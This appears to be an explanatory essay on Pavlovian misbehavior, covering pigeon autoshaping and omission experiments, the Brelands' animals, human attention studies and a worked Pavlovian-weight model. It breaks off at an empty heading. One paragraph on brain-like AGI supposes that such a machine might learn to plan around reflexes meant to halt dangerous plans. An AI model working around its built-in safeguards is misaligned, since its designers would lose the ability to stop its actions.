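# Pavlovian Misbehavior: When Hardwired Responses Override Goals, in Animals, People and Brain-like AGI

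## What is a Pavlovian response, and how does it differ from acting for a goal?

A Pavlovian response is a response of fixed form, such as approach, withdrawal or freezing, that an animal or person makes to a significant outcome, or to a cue that predicts one, whether or not the response does any good. The name comes from the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs salivated at signals for food. An instrumental action is one that the animal chooses or learns because of its consequences, as when a rat presses a lever because pressing has produced food. The two usually coincide. For example, an animal usually gets food by walking towards it. But sometimes the Pavlovian response makes the animal lose out on something it is otherwise working for, and psychologists call this misbehavior.

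### Procedures and what they leave open

The distinction began with two kinds of experiment. In a Pavlovian procedure, the experimenter delivers the outcome whatever the animal does, so meat follows the bell whether or not the dog salivates. In an instrumental procedure, which many psychologists call operant, the outcome depends on the animal's behavior, so food arrives only if the animal presses a lever. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) draw this distinction in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, and add that many behaviors, including walking, can occur under either kind of control.

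The training procedure alone does not show which system produced a response. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner came close to assuming that it does. Lewon and Domjan (2026) argue in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* that Skinner treated a difference between procedures as a difference between learning processes, and that later evidence has counted against this view. The standard "operant" responses of the laboratory, the pigeon's key peck and the rat's lever press, both appear under purely Pavlovian procedures. In one experiment they describe, a lit lever slid into the chamber for 15 seconds and food followed, regardless of what the rat did. The rats came to approach, lick and gnaw the lever. Rats that received rewarding brain stimulation instead of food mostly sniffed and pawed at it.

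Behavior in an instrumental procedure may also be Pavlovian, because every such procedure pairs a cue with an outcome. A rat that earns food by pressing a lever sees the lever shortly before the food comes, so the sight of the lever is paired with food, as Pavlov's bell was. An experimenter can rule out instrumental reward by making the response cancel the outcome. Lewon and Domjan doubt that anyone could design a similar test to rule out Pavlovian learning, because removing the pairing of cue and outcome would dismantle the instrumental procedure.

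Punishment raises the same difficulty. *Retrosplenial cortex and aversive conditioning*, a 2024 review, describes a long series of experiments in which rabbits in a running wheel heard a tone and then received a shock to the foot unless they stepped or hopped far enough to turn the wheel by two degrees. Michael Gabriel, who led the work, often called this instrumental avoidance. But a rabbit that had learned only that a shock follows the tone might step by reflex, without knowing that stepping prevents the shock. The two accounts predict the same behavior while the rabbit is first learning the task.

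### The response, the prediction and its value

People often conflate three parts of a Pavlovian response: the movement, the prediction that triggers it, and the value of what the animal predicts. The movement can be hardwired, meaning specified by evolution or, in a machine, by a designer, even though the animal still has to learn what should trigger it.

The best evidence for this comes from newly hatched chicks. In *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, Woodruff and Starr (1978) fed the birds by hand in the dark, so that no chick had ever approached or pecked at the food or water used in its training. They then lit a small key on the wall for six seconds, lifted the chick out of the box and put a little mash or a drop of water into its beak. After 10 to 16 pairings with food, the chicks began to approach the key, and soon they pecked it as a chicken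 pecks grain, in quick jabs with the beak open. Chicks that received water took longer to start, and they stretched their necks slowly and made scooping or nibbling motions against the dry key. The four food chicks made 137 pecks and 3 drinking motions at the key that signaled food, and the four water chicks made 5 pecks and 142 drinking motions at the key that signaled water. Four more chicks, which received sand, never approached the key that preceded it.

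Reward could hardly have taught the birds these movements. The food chicks had never picked up food themselves, the water chicks had never taken water themselves, and touching the key canceled the delivery. The chicks also weren't repeating their reaction to the delivery, because mash or water in the beak led only to swallowing and some restless shifting about. Woodruff and Starr call this "learned release," meaning that the movement already exists and learning determines which sight triggers it. The groups were tiny, and the person who fed each chick also scored its movements. But a second observer, who sometimes watched on closed-circuit television, agreed almost completely, and the counts were so lopsided that scoring errors are not a serious worry.

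Predicting an outcome is also separate from valuing it, because an animal may want the same outcome one day and not another. *Reward Bases* (2024) recounts a classic experiment in which the appearance of one lever signaled to rats that sugar solution was about to enter their mouths, and the appearance of another signaled a salt solution, which they disliked. The experimenters then injected drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation. The rats immediately responded positively to the salt lever, although salt had never been a reward for them. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes related findings in which salt-depleted rats sought out and drank a bitter or sour liquid that they had earlier tasted mixed with salt, even when it contained no salt and they had not tasted any since becoming depleted. In these cases, the rats still predicted that the cue went with salt,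 but their behavior changed because they now valued salt more.

### Goal-directed action and habit

Instrumental actions can be habitual or goal-directed. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, quoted in *Motivational control of habits*, described habits as behaviors "simply triggered by the appropriate stimulus", and goal-directed actions as ones that depend on the goal's current value and on knowledge of what the action brings about. In Dayan and colleagues' computational account, goal-directed control uses a model of the task to work forward from each action to its likely result, while habitual control looks up a value stored from past experience. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, match goal-directed control to what computer scientists call model-based methods, and habitual control to model-free methods.

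To test whether an animal is acting for a goal, researchers usually make the reward less valuable and see whether the animal keeps responding. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group spent two days on the final training schedule and the other spent seven. Before a test, each mouse had 45 minutes to drink as much as it wanted of the flavor it had been earning. Mice in the two-day group then pressed less than they did after filling up on the other flavor, while mice in the seven-day group pressed about as much either way. In a second test, the drink arrived automatically every 20 seconds, but pressing the lever restarted the wait. The seven-day group pressed more than the two-day group and received fewer drinks. When the researchers inhibited neurons in the dorsolateral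 striatum, a deep brain region long linked to habit, mice in the seven-day group again became sensitive to both the drink's lower value and the new effect of pressing.

The shift from goal to habit has been much harder to produce in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, gave 107 students either one or three days of practice at pressing keys for money, then devalued one of the two outcomes by turning it into a loss. The extra practice made no difference. Most students adjusted, and those who kept pressing for the devalued outcome tended to be the ones for whom the devaluation had not worked, in some cases because they had misunderstood the instructions. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed to detect a shift to habit with the other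 standard test, in which responding prevents the reward. So the distinction between the two kinds of control is useful for people as well as mice, but the evidence that repetition turns one into the other comes mainly from animals.

A habit is easy to mistake for a Pavlovian response. Manusky's overtrained mice kept pressing when pressing delayed their drink, and Woodruff and Starr's chicks kept pecking when pecking canceled their food. The mice had formed a habit over days of earning drinks by pressing, and the same reward could presumably have trained them to do something else. The chicks' response was Pavlovian, since pecking had never earned them anything and the kind of outcome, food or water, determined what they did.

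In Dayan and colleagues' account, the Pavlovian and instrumental systems can value exactly the same things, so a Pavlovian response need not serve a separate goal that conflicts with the animal's other goals. The difference is that the Pavlovian system has only a small, rigid set of actions for pursuing what it values, mostly approach and withdrawal.

### Values, errors and choices

Models of these systems borrow four quantities from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act from reward and punishment. The state value, V, is the reward the agent expects in a situation, given how it usually behaves there. The action value, Q, is the reward it expects from taking one particular action in that situation. The prediction error, δ (delta), is the gap between the reward that arrives, r, and the reward expected:

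δ = r − V

Learning moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence. The learning rate η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far:

V ← V + ηδ

With η at 0.2 and a reward of 1 on every trial, V climbs from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36, then to 0.49, and so on towards 1. Each error is smaller than the last. Action values follow the same rule, except that the agent updates only the action it has just taken:

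Q(a) ← Q(a) + η(r − Q(a))

When a reward is several steps away, the prediction error also includes the value of the next situation, discounted for delay. Mahajan and Seymour note that such errors have long been associated with brief bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine neurons.

The agent still has to choose. Under the softmax rule it usually takes the action with the higher value, but not always:

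P(A) = e^(μQ(A)) / (e^(μQ(A)) + e^(μQ(B)))

P(A) is the probability of choosing action A over action B, and μ (mu) sets how strongly the agent favors the better action. Suppose A always earns 1, B always earns 0, and the agent has learned this. If μ is 0, the agent chooses at random. It picks A on 73% of trials at μ = 1, 95% at μ = 3, and more than 99% at μ = 5.

In the same example, at μ = 3, V settles at about 0.95 because the agent collects its reward on 95% of trials. This value shows that the situation is good, but not which action to take. Dayan and colleagues point out that adding V to the value of every action, or subtracting it from every action's value, leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. V can affect the choice only if something ties it to one action and not to the others.

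*Action versus valence in decision making* (Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues, 2014) describes Pavlovian control as a hardwired coupling of action with valence, which is whether a cue signals something good or bad. Expected reward promotes approach and activity, while expected punishment promotes holding back or, in some cases, active escape. An instrumental learner should find it as easy to keep still for a reward as to act for one. Models of the conflict between the two systems add a Pavlovian bias to the instrumental values, often scaled by a number called the Pavlovian weight.

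These formulas are incomplete because a V learned this way is a running average of past rewards. It cannot account for the salt-deprived rats, which became attracted to the salt lever before salt had ever rewarded them. Some of a cue's value must come from the animal's present bodily state, though researchers still debated how directly when Dayan and colleagues wrote.

### Why evolution might fix a response in advance

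Mahajan and Seymour begin their review by pointing out that learning from experience means making mistakes, and some mistakes are fatal. In their account, inborn tendencies are a first line of defense that shapes behavior well before the animal has learned what its actions are worth. These tendencies can also speed up learning. According to Dayan and colleagues, pigeons come to peck a lit key reliably sooner if food simply follows the light than if they have to peck to earn it.

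A fixed response also requires little computation. Planning requires a model of the world and a search through it, and even a habit requires a stored value for each action. A rule such as "approach what predicts food" requires only one prediction and no comparison of alternatives.

The rule is usually right, because food seldom moves away from an animal that walks towards it. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested chicks in a runway where it did. Forty hungry chicks went in one at a time with a familiar food cup that moved whenever they moved, in the same direction. For half of them, the cup moved half as far as they did, so walking towards it still worked, and these chicks did well. For the others, it moved twice as far, so they could reach the food only by walking away and letting the cup catch up. They did not learn to do this.

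No single response is best for every threat. Dayan and colleagues observe that food almost always draws an animal closer, while a threat may make it withdraw, freeze or, in extreme circumstances, attack. This is one reason researchers have found it harder to put Pavlovian and instrumental control in conflict with punishment than with reward.

We can only infer how far evolution tuned these responses, because nobody can measure how much approach and freezing benefited ancestral animals. Guitart-Masip and colleagues write that ancestral environments "plausibly" perfected these responses, and Dayan and colleagues hedge similarly. The evolutionary argument does explain why such responses would persist despite sometimes doing harm, as when pigeons keep pecking a lit key even though they are rewarded only if they leave it alone. Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011), in *Disentangling the Roles of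 Approach, Activation and Valence*, describe the influences on instrumental action as both "benevolent and malevolent".

Designers of a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses learning and decision algorithms similar to the brain's, could face the same trade-off. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of such systems, describes the brain as a Learning Subsystem of large-scale learning algorithms combined with a Steering Subsystem of specific evolved reflexes. If a machine built this way had its own reflexes, they might stop it in the middle of a dangerous plan, or it might learn to plan around them.

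## Why do animals keep approaching a cue when doing so costs them food?

Pigeons peck at a light that signals food, and many keep pecking even when every peck cancels the food. Psychologists discovered that pigeons peck at such a light while looking for an easier way to train them. Before an experiment on rewarded key pecking, someone had to shape each pigeon's behavior, giving it grain first for moving towards the key and later only for touching it. Brown and Jenkins (1968) wanted to see whether a pigeon would start pecking without this training. They lit a key on the wall, and when the light ended, a feeder below it delivered grain whatever the bird did. Lewon and Domjan report that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, and that most of them first did so between trials 20 and 40. The procedure became known as autoshaping.

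The birds didn't have to peck to get grain, but grain arrived soon after they pecked and might have rewarded the pecks by accident. Accidental reward can't explain a bird's first peck, however, because there was no earlier peck to reward. Brown and Jenkins therefore focused on first pecks, which came more readily when the light preceded the grain than when the grain preceded the light or the two were unrelated.

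That left open what kept the birds pecking afterwards. An omission schedule, in which the response cancels the reward, can settle this. Sheffield had invented the method for dogs, withholding food on any trial in which the dog salivated at the signal. One dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 such trials.

### The Williams and Williams experiments

Williams and Williams (1969) applied the omission schedule to pecking, in a procedure now called negative automaintenance. A key lit up for six seconds, and grain followed if the pigeon didn't peck it. A peck turned the light off at once and cancelled the grain, so a pigeon could get the most food by never pecking.

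Of the 13 pigeons tested, ten were under the omission rule from the first pairing of light and food, so grain had never followed a peck at the key. All ten began to peck anyway, and nine continued. The other three had received food for pecking before the rule changed. According to Lewon and Domjan, these birds slowed down slightly but kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials.

A single peck cancelled the grain, so the share of trials with a peck is also the share of food lost, and it varied a good deal between birds. Judging by a later experimenter's comparison, ten of the 13 pecked on fewer than 47% of trials. One pigeon, P19, did much better than most and collected over 90% of the available food (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014, *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*).

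Williams and Williams ran three further experiments. The first confirmed that the birds pecked only if food followed the light at least some of the time, so they weren't simply fond of pecking at lights.

In the next experiment, a second key turned on and off with the first, and pecking it had no effect on the food. The pigeons came to peck mostly at this harmless key. When the experimenters switched the roles of the two keys without any signal, the birds soon switched as well. They could evidently direct their pecks to the key that did not lose them food, even though they could not stop pecking.

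The last experiment added a third key that was also harmless to peck. It stayed lit all the time and changed position after each trial. Most pigeons pecked it when it was the only key available but ignored it once either of the other keys was in use. A harmless key drew pecks away from the key that lost them food only if it, too, lit up shortly before food.

### Why reward learning predicts something else

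A learner that relied only on action values would end up waiting on 95% of trials under the softmax rule with μ = 3, because waiting always earns food and pecking never does. A lower μ would produce more pecking, but only by making the learner's choices more random. It would then peck just as often at a light unrelated to food, whereas pigeons peck less at such a light.

Dayan and colleagues point out that the standard theory doesn't connect the expectation of food with pecking in particular, and has no way for such a connection to override a better action. A reward learner treats "peck" and "wait" as interchangeable labels, but a pigeon finds it far easier to peck for food than to wait for it.

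If the peck is a Pavlovian response to a signal for food, the schedule sustains it. Each trial without a peck ends in grain, which strengthens the link between light and food and makes the next peck more likely, while each peck prevents the grain and weakens the link. A pigeon that pecks on 40% of trials still sees food follow the light on the other 60%, so the light remains a fairly good signal. In simulations by Lesaint and colleagues, pecking rose and fell for this reason and never died out. Dayan and colleagues formally modeled the same conflict, and in their model the Pavlovian weight determines how much food the bird gives up.

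Some psychologists looked for a hidden reward instead. In the original procedure, the light went out just as the grain arrived, so the light going out might have become a small reward, and a peck also turned the light off. Schwartz (1972), in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking*, tested this with four new pigeons. He kept the key lit while the bird ate, so the light now went out at the end of the meal, which if anything should have made the light going out unpleasant. For two of the birds, a peck still turned off the light, and they pecked on 50% and 47% of trials. For the other two, a peck canceled the grain but left the light on for its full six seconds, and they pecked on 66% and 65% of trials.

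Pigeons differ so much that a gap between two pairs of birds means little, and Schwartz drew no strong conclusion from it. But removing the supposed reward clearly had not stopped the pecking. Hursh and colleagues (1974) still argued that the light going out rewarded the minority of their pigeons that kept pecking. Schwartz's last two birds are hard to explain this way, because their pecks had no effect on the light.

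Food may also reward what a pigeon does before it pecks. The bird first turns to the key and moves towards it, and in ordinary autoshaping the grain often arrives just afterwards. Wessells (1974), in *The effects of reinforcement upon the prepecking behaviors of pigeons*, filmed three birds and watched the recordings in slow motion. Turning and approaching became more frequent before the birds began to peck regularly. He then took two pigeons already pecking on at least 90% of trials and changed the rule, so that approaching the key turned off the light and canceled the food. Their approaches fell to zero. Wessells concluded that food may reward the approach, and that the peck may come along with it as part of the same feeding sequence.

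Wessells's result does not fit easily with a purely Pavlovian account, though it rests on two birds and on his own judgment of when a bird had entered the front left quarter of the chamber. Other experimenters tested that account by putting a barrier between the pigeon and the key while they paired the light with food. Once they removed the barrier, birds that had seen the pairing pecked sooner than birds that had not. A further experiment ruled out the possibility that the birds had learned by approaching the light while they watched. So the pairing alone can prepare a bird to peck. Wessells's result may instead mean that pigeons learn to stay away from the key more easily than they learn to stand next to it without pecking.

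### Do the birds notice what pecking costs?

Schwartz and Williams showed in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* that pigeons can detect when pecking cancels their food, so they don't keep pecking simply because they miss the rule. Eight pigeons saw a red key on some trials and a white key on others. Pecking the red key canceled the food. The white key was followed by food just as often as the red one, whether or not the bird pecked it. If the pigeons had been responding only to how well each color predicted food, they should have pecked both keys equally. All eight pecked the white key substantially more, and they preferred it when both keys lit up together. When the experimenters swapped the colors, the birds' preference reversed.

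So losing food reduced the birds' pecking without ending it. Schwartz and Williams's other paper, *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), suggests why. They measured how long each peck lasted and found that almost all pecks on the omission schedule were short, under 20 milliseconds. When pigeons earned food by pecking, either after a set time or after a set number of pecks, their pecks generally lasted two to five times as long. A bird's first pecks were short whatever the procedure. Rewarding only one type of peck changed how many long pecks the birds made, but not how many short ones.

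Schwartz and Williams proposed that the short peck is part of how pigeons normally feed and is promoted by food itself, while the long peck depends on whether it earns food. An ordinary key records both as the same response. On this view, a pigeon on the omission schedule has learned not to make long pecks, and the remaining pecks are short ones promoted by food. This might also explain part of the difference between the red and white keys, since food sometimes happened to follow a peck at the white key, which could have encouraged some long pecks there.

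If pecking comes from feeding, a signal for shock should not produce it, even when pecking would help. *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973) found this. One key color signaled food, another signaled shock, and a peck canceled whichever was coming. The pigeons pecked at the food signal and lost their food, but they did not peck at the shock signal, so they received shocks they could have prevented. A system that learned only from consequences would have done the opposite in both cases.

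### How strong is the effect?

Later experimenters often found much less pecking than Williams and Williams had. In one study of crows and pigeons, responding dropped markedly once it began to cancel food. The untrained pigeons stopped quickly and those with several years of training much more slowly, but in the end six of the eight pecked little or not at all. They pecked steadily again when the original rule returned, so they had not lost the ability or the appetite. In *Within‐Session Changes in Responding During Autoshaping and Automaintenance Procedures* (1996), only one of four pigeons pecked when pecking canceled the food.

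The most direct challenge came from Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*. They put 12 pigeons on an omission schedule for 17 to 27 sessions. Beforehand, some had 14 to 16 sessions of ordinary light-food pairings, some had 168 to 237, and others had 4 to 10 sessions of earning food by pecking. Pecking nearly disappeared in every condition, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. Sanabria and colleagues estimated that the rate was heading towards the level expected of a pigeon with no particular reason to peck.

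These numbers are hard to compare with the earlier ones, because Williams and Williams counted trials with a peck, while Sanabria and colleagues counted pecks per minute. If the 1.3 pecks per minute covers only the time when the key was lit, and each lighting lasted six seconds, as in the 1969 experiment, these birds would have pecked about once every eight trials. They would have lost at most 13% of their food, compared with 47% to 66% for Schwartz's birds.

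Differences in procedure may explain some of this gap. In the 1969 experiment, a peck turned off the light, whereas Sanabria and colleagues left it on for a fixed time and let the bird peck repeatedly. But that change alone doesn't seem to reduce pecking, because the two pigeons that pecked most in Schwartz's experiment were the ones whose light stayed on. Training history clearly affects how quickly pigeons stop, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Sanabria's birds nearly stopped pecking after both short and long training.

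Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds themselves differed. When a lever signals food, some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and gnaw it, while others, called goal-trackers, go straight to where the food will appear. The model they use has one system that plans from the consequences of each action and another that attaches value to objects such as the key and draws the animal towards them. Simulated pigeons never stop pecking when the second system has more weight, but when it has less, they stop after a few exploratory pecks, as P19 and the birds in the 2006 study did.

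The model shows that one mechanism could produce both results, but not that it actually produced them. Lesaint and colleagues chose its settings by hand to match the general pattern of the data. For their explanation to work, nearly all of the pigeons in the 1969 study must have been sign-trackers and nearly all of those in the 2006 study goal-trackers, which is unlikely by chance. They mention breeding, housing and training as possible causes of this difference. An experimenter could test the idea by recording where each bird goes when the light is on, before introducing the omission rule, and checking whether this predicts how long it keeps pecking afterward.

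The dispute is mainly about how long pecking lasts and doesn't affect the evidence on how it begins. All the pigeons in the 2006 study had previously received food after pecking, so their results can't show whether pecking would have started without that experience. Ten pigeons in the 1969 study had never received food after pecking the key, and all ten started pecking. Lewon and Domjan (2026) consider it well established that a Pavlovian response can develop even though it always cancels the reward. The evidence supports this, but not the stronger claim, common in summaries of the 1969 study, that pigeons are unable to stop.

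### Tokens, fences and levers

Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who trained animals for shows and advertising, had described similar problems in a 1961 paper, *The Misbehavior of Organisms*. They taught animals to pick up an object and drop it into a container in exchange for food. The animals learned this and then got worse at it. Raccoons rubbed their coins together instead of letting go. Pigs that were supposed to carry large wooden coins to a bank kept dropping them on the way and pushing them along the ground with their snouts, as pigs do when they look for food.

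The animals got worse with practice, though learning from reward alone should have made them faster, because every delay postponed their food. Each successful trial rewarded the action but also paired the coin with food again. Dayan and colleagues describe the rewarded action in such cases as gradually overwhelmed by the Pavlovian one. The Brelands were reporting what went wrong in their business and had no control groups, so the pigeon experiments are better evidence. But the Brelands' cases suggest that the problem can arise even when nobody designs a schedule to produce it.

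Food itself can draw an animal in the same way as a cue for food. Hershberger's chicks, for example, never learned to walk away from a food cup to reach it. The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had seen something similar decades earlier in a dog. When food lay some distance beyond a fence, the dog ran around the fence to get it. When Köhler dropped the food just on the other side of the wire, directly in front of the dog, the dog stood with its nose to the fence, even though it had shown that it knew the way around.

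Dayan and colleagues think that Pavlovian responses look short-sighted because they direct the body towards whatever reward, or signal of reward, is within reach. They suggest that a dieter who eats a cream bun may have the same goal throughout, and that the sight of the bun triggers an approach response that works against that goal. The usual explanations are that people discount the future too steeply, or that an emotional system with short-term goals overrides a deliberate one with long-term goals. Dayan and colleagues support their explanation with simulations, not data from dieters, so it is best read as an alternative hypothesis.

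Omission experiments with rats usually use a lever as the signal for food. Lewon and Domjan cite work by Atnip in which rats began to press the lever even though pressing canceled the food. But counting presses alone can understate how much the lever attracts rats. Chang and Smith (2016) found that rats on an omission schedule pressed less but kept approaching the lever and investigating it in gentler ways that did not cancel their food. The pigeons did something similar when they moved their pecks to a key that did not cancel theirs. Species also differ. Guinea pigs touched a lever far less once touching it canceled their food.

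### Where people look

People have trouble holding still to win a reward in go/no-go tasks. *When goals conflict with values* (Le Pelley, Pearson and colleagues, 2015) introduced a closer human counterpart of the omission schedule, which uses eye movements. A participant sees several shapes on a screen and earns money by looking quickly at one of them, such as a diamond among circles. One of the circles is colored, and its color shows whether the trial is worth a lot or a little. Looking at this circle before the diamond cancels the payment. Participants looked at the circle more often when it signaled a large reward, even though they had more reason to avoid it then, and so they lost more of the large rewards than of the small ones.

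Pearson and Le Pelley (2020), in *Learning to avoid looking*, then tested whether the penalty affected where people looked, using much the same logic as Schwartz and Williams had with the red and white keys. Forty-nine students did the standard task, with 10 cents available on some trials and 1 cent on others. Another 49 were each paired with one of these students and saw the same displays in the same order. They lost their reward whenever their partner had lost it, regardless of where they themselves looked.

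| Colored circle signals | Looking cancels the reward | Looking makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 12.9% of trials | 16.4% of trials |
| 1 cent | 10.0% of trials | 10.0% of trials |

Both groups looked at the circle more when it signaled the larger reward, but this bias was smaller in the group penalized for looking. The statistical evidence for this difference is modest. The difference was clearest in the second half of the session, after the students had had time to learn what the colors meant. As with the pigeons, the penalty weakened the response without removing it.

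The students also lost much less from this bias than pigeons do. Each student had 200 trials worth 10 cents apiece. Looking at the circle on 12.9% of them instead of 10.0% meant losing about six more rewards, or 60 cents, while the average student went home with around 21 Australian dollars. A quick glance is also a weaker form of approach than walking up to a key and pecking it.

Participants might have been looking at the circle on purpose, to find out how much the trial was worth. Watson, Pearson and colleagues tested this in *Attentional capture by Pavlovian reward-signalling distractors in visual search* (2019). In their experiment, 263 students pressed a key to report a detail inside the diamond and earned more points for faster answers. No rule canceled the reward, but any distraction lost them points. They were slower when the circle's color signaled a large reward. The experimenters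 then announced that there would be no more points and checked that everyone had understood. Although the color was no longer useful, it kept slowing them by about as much as before over the remaining 48 trials.

The effect also occurs when the circle is not the only colored shape. In *Don’t let it distract you*, Failing and colleagues colored all of the shapes, told participants which colors signaled high and low rewards, and warned them that looking at those shapes would cancel the payment. People still looked more at the shape that signaled the high reward. *Testing reward‐cue attentional salience* objects that telling people to ignore something can draw their attention to it, just as telling them not to think of a white bear makes them think of one. That may have happened here, but it is less likely to explain the results of Pearson and Le Pelley, who told their students only that they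 should look at the diamond quickly and directly and that their pay depended on speed and accuracy.

The bias is strongest in the fastest eye movements, which begin about 200 milliseconds after the shapes appear. In *Mixed signals*, a cue that signaled reward also indicated that the target would probably appear on the opposite side of the screen. Participants could use this information when the delay between the cue and the target was longer, but not when it was short. People seem to be attracted to the cue first and to need time to correct for it.

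It is less clear whether people look at a cue because of what its reward is worth now or what it used to be worth. In *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli*, Le, Watson and Le Pelley (2024) had students win pictures of fruit, one kind worth 500 points and the other worth 10. The color of a circle signaled which fruit was available, and looking at the circle canceled the reward. After training, the researchers told 51 students that both fruits were now worth 10 points, and 55 others that both were now worth 500. Both groups kept looking more at the color that had signaled the more valuable fruit. In another experiment, the two fruits exchanged values. Knowing about the exchange was not enough to change where people looked, but their gaze shifted once they had seen themselves win the fruits at the new values.

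Le and colleagues suggest that people update their attention only when the difference in value makes the effort worthwhile. The salt-deprived rats, by contrast, changed their response to the salt lever immediately. But the rats' bodies had changed, while the students had only received new instructions, which may be a weaker way of changing a cue's value.

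## How strong must the reflex be before it defeats the goal?

On an omission schedule, some pigeons lose more than half their food and others lose almost none. Dayan and colleagues built a model in which changing one number, the Pavlovian weight ω (omega), can produce either result. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, so we can use it to calculate how strong a reflex has to be before it defeats a goal.

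### The push towards pecking

On each trial, the simulated pigeon either withholds its peck (N, "no-go") and earns a reward of 1, or pecks (G, "go") and earns nothing. It learns the average reward per trial, V, and the expected reward for each action, Q_N and Q_G. The instrumental system ranks the actions by their advantage, Q − V, which is how much better each one is than the average. With the sharpness of choice, μ, set to 5, this system alone would learn to withhold almost every time.

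Dayan and colleagues then label pecking as the Pavlovian action and give it an extra push equal to V. The more food the bird expects, the stronger the urge to peck. The weight ω, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much this push counts compared with the advantages:

Withhold: (1 − ω)(Q_N − V)

Peck: (1 − ω)(Q_G − V) + ωV

The softmax rule depends only on the difference between these two scores, so the probability of correctly withholding is

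p = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(Q_N − Q_G) − ωV])

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0, 73% for 1 and 27% for −1. V no longer cancels out, because the push makes the tendency to peck depend on it.

A single meal can make the bird more or less likely to withhold on the next trial, depending on ω. Suppose all the values start at zero, the learning rate is 0.2, and the bird withholds on its first trial. The food raises both Q_N and V to 0.2. If ω is 0.2, the probability of withholding on the next trial rises from 50% to 65%. If ω is 0.8, it falls to 35%, because the meal has strengthened the urge to peck more than the preference for waiting.

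### Where the pecking settles

With enough experience, the bird learns that withholding always pays and pecking never does, so Q_N reaches 1 and Q_G stays at 0. V approaches the share of trials that end in food, which is p itself. Putting these values into the equation gives

p = σ(μ[(1 − ω) − ωp])

As p increases, the left side rises and, for any ω above zero, the right side falls, so exactly one value of p satisfies the equation. Dayan and colleagues simulated weights of 0.2 and 0.8 at μ = 5, and noted that at ω = 2/3 the solution is p = 1/2 for any μ. The other entries below come from solving their equation.

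| Pavlovian weight ω | p at μ = 1 | p at μ = 5 | p at μ = 20 | Limit as μ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0 |

The limits in the last column follow from the same equation, though Dayan and colleagues do not give them. When μ is very large, the bird withholds every time if the number in the square brackets is even slightly positive, and pecks every time if it is even slightly negative. If ω is below 1/2, the number stays positive even when the bird collects all its food, so p goes to 1. If ω is above 1/2, constant withholding would make the number negative and constant pecking would make it positive (or zero, at ω = 1), so neither can last. The bird settles where the number is close to zero, which gives p = (1 − ω)/ω.

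So the reflex can defeat the goal in two senses. Once ω passes 1/2, the bird loses some food however sharply it chooses. Once ω passes 2/3, it loses more than half, and choosing more sharply increases the loss. Sharper choices normally help, but μ multiplies the Pavlovian push as well as the instrumental advantages, so raising it favors whichever is stronger.

The same reasoning applies to the size of the reward. If the food were worth R instead of 1, every value in the equation would be R times as large, which has the same effect as multiplying μ by R. More food would therefore help a bird with ω below 2/3 and hurt a bird with ω above 2/3.

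Pearson and Le Pelley's students don't fit this rule. They looked at the colored circle on only about an eighth of the 10-cent trials, which would put their ω below 2/3, yet they looked at it more often when more money was at stake. The model could produce both results if it included a constant preference for looking at the diamond, which the students had because the experimenters told them to look there.

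### Why the urge limits itself

Even at ω = 1, when the instrumental system has no influence, the bird still withholds its peck on 24% of trials at μ = 5. This happens because pecks lower V and weaken the urge to peck, while meals restore the urge. The same feedback keeps the light a fairly good signal of food for real pigeons.

A bird with ω = 0.8 and μ = 5 settles at V = 0.38 and pecks on 62% of trials. With a learning rate of 0.2, one meal raises V from there to 0.50 and the probability of a peck on the next trial to 73%, while one peck lowers them to 0.30 and 55%. The learning rate affects the size of these swings around the balance point, but not the balance point itself.

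This protection depends on the omission schedule, in which responding lowers the expectation that drives the response. If something else kept V at 1, such as extra trials on which food followed the light whatever the bird did, the same bird would withhold the response on only 5% of trials. If a reflex made an animal lose something other than the predicted reward, that loss would not weaken the reflex in this way.

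### Can ω be estimated from how often a pigeon pecks?

If the model is right, any settled bird that pecks on more than half of its trials must have a weight above 2/3, because p is one half at ω = 2/3. Two of Schwartz's four pigeons meet this condition, with pecks on 65% and 66% of trials.

Lower rates are harder to interpret. The birds in Sanabria and colleagues' 2006 study probably pecked on at most about 13% of trials. A bird pecking at that rate could have a Pavlovian weight of 0.33 with μ at 5, or it could have no Pavlovian urge and simply choose less sharply, with μ at about 1.9. An experimenter could separate these explanations by also giving the bird a choice between two keys that attract it equally, where the Pavlovian push would cancel out.

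Dayan and colleagues did not estimate ω from any animal. They expected it to be fairly high in general, because evolution has presumably tuned Pavlovian responses to be useful, and they suggested that self-control might consist of lowering ω when those responses do harm. They also suggested that the brain might set ω according to how reliable each system seems.

### A light that bends the route

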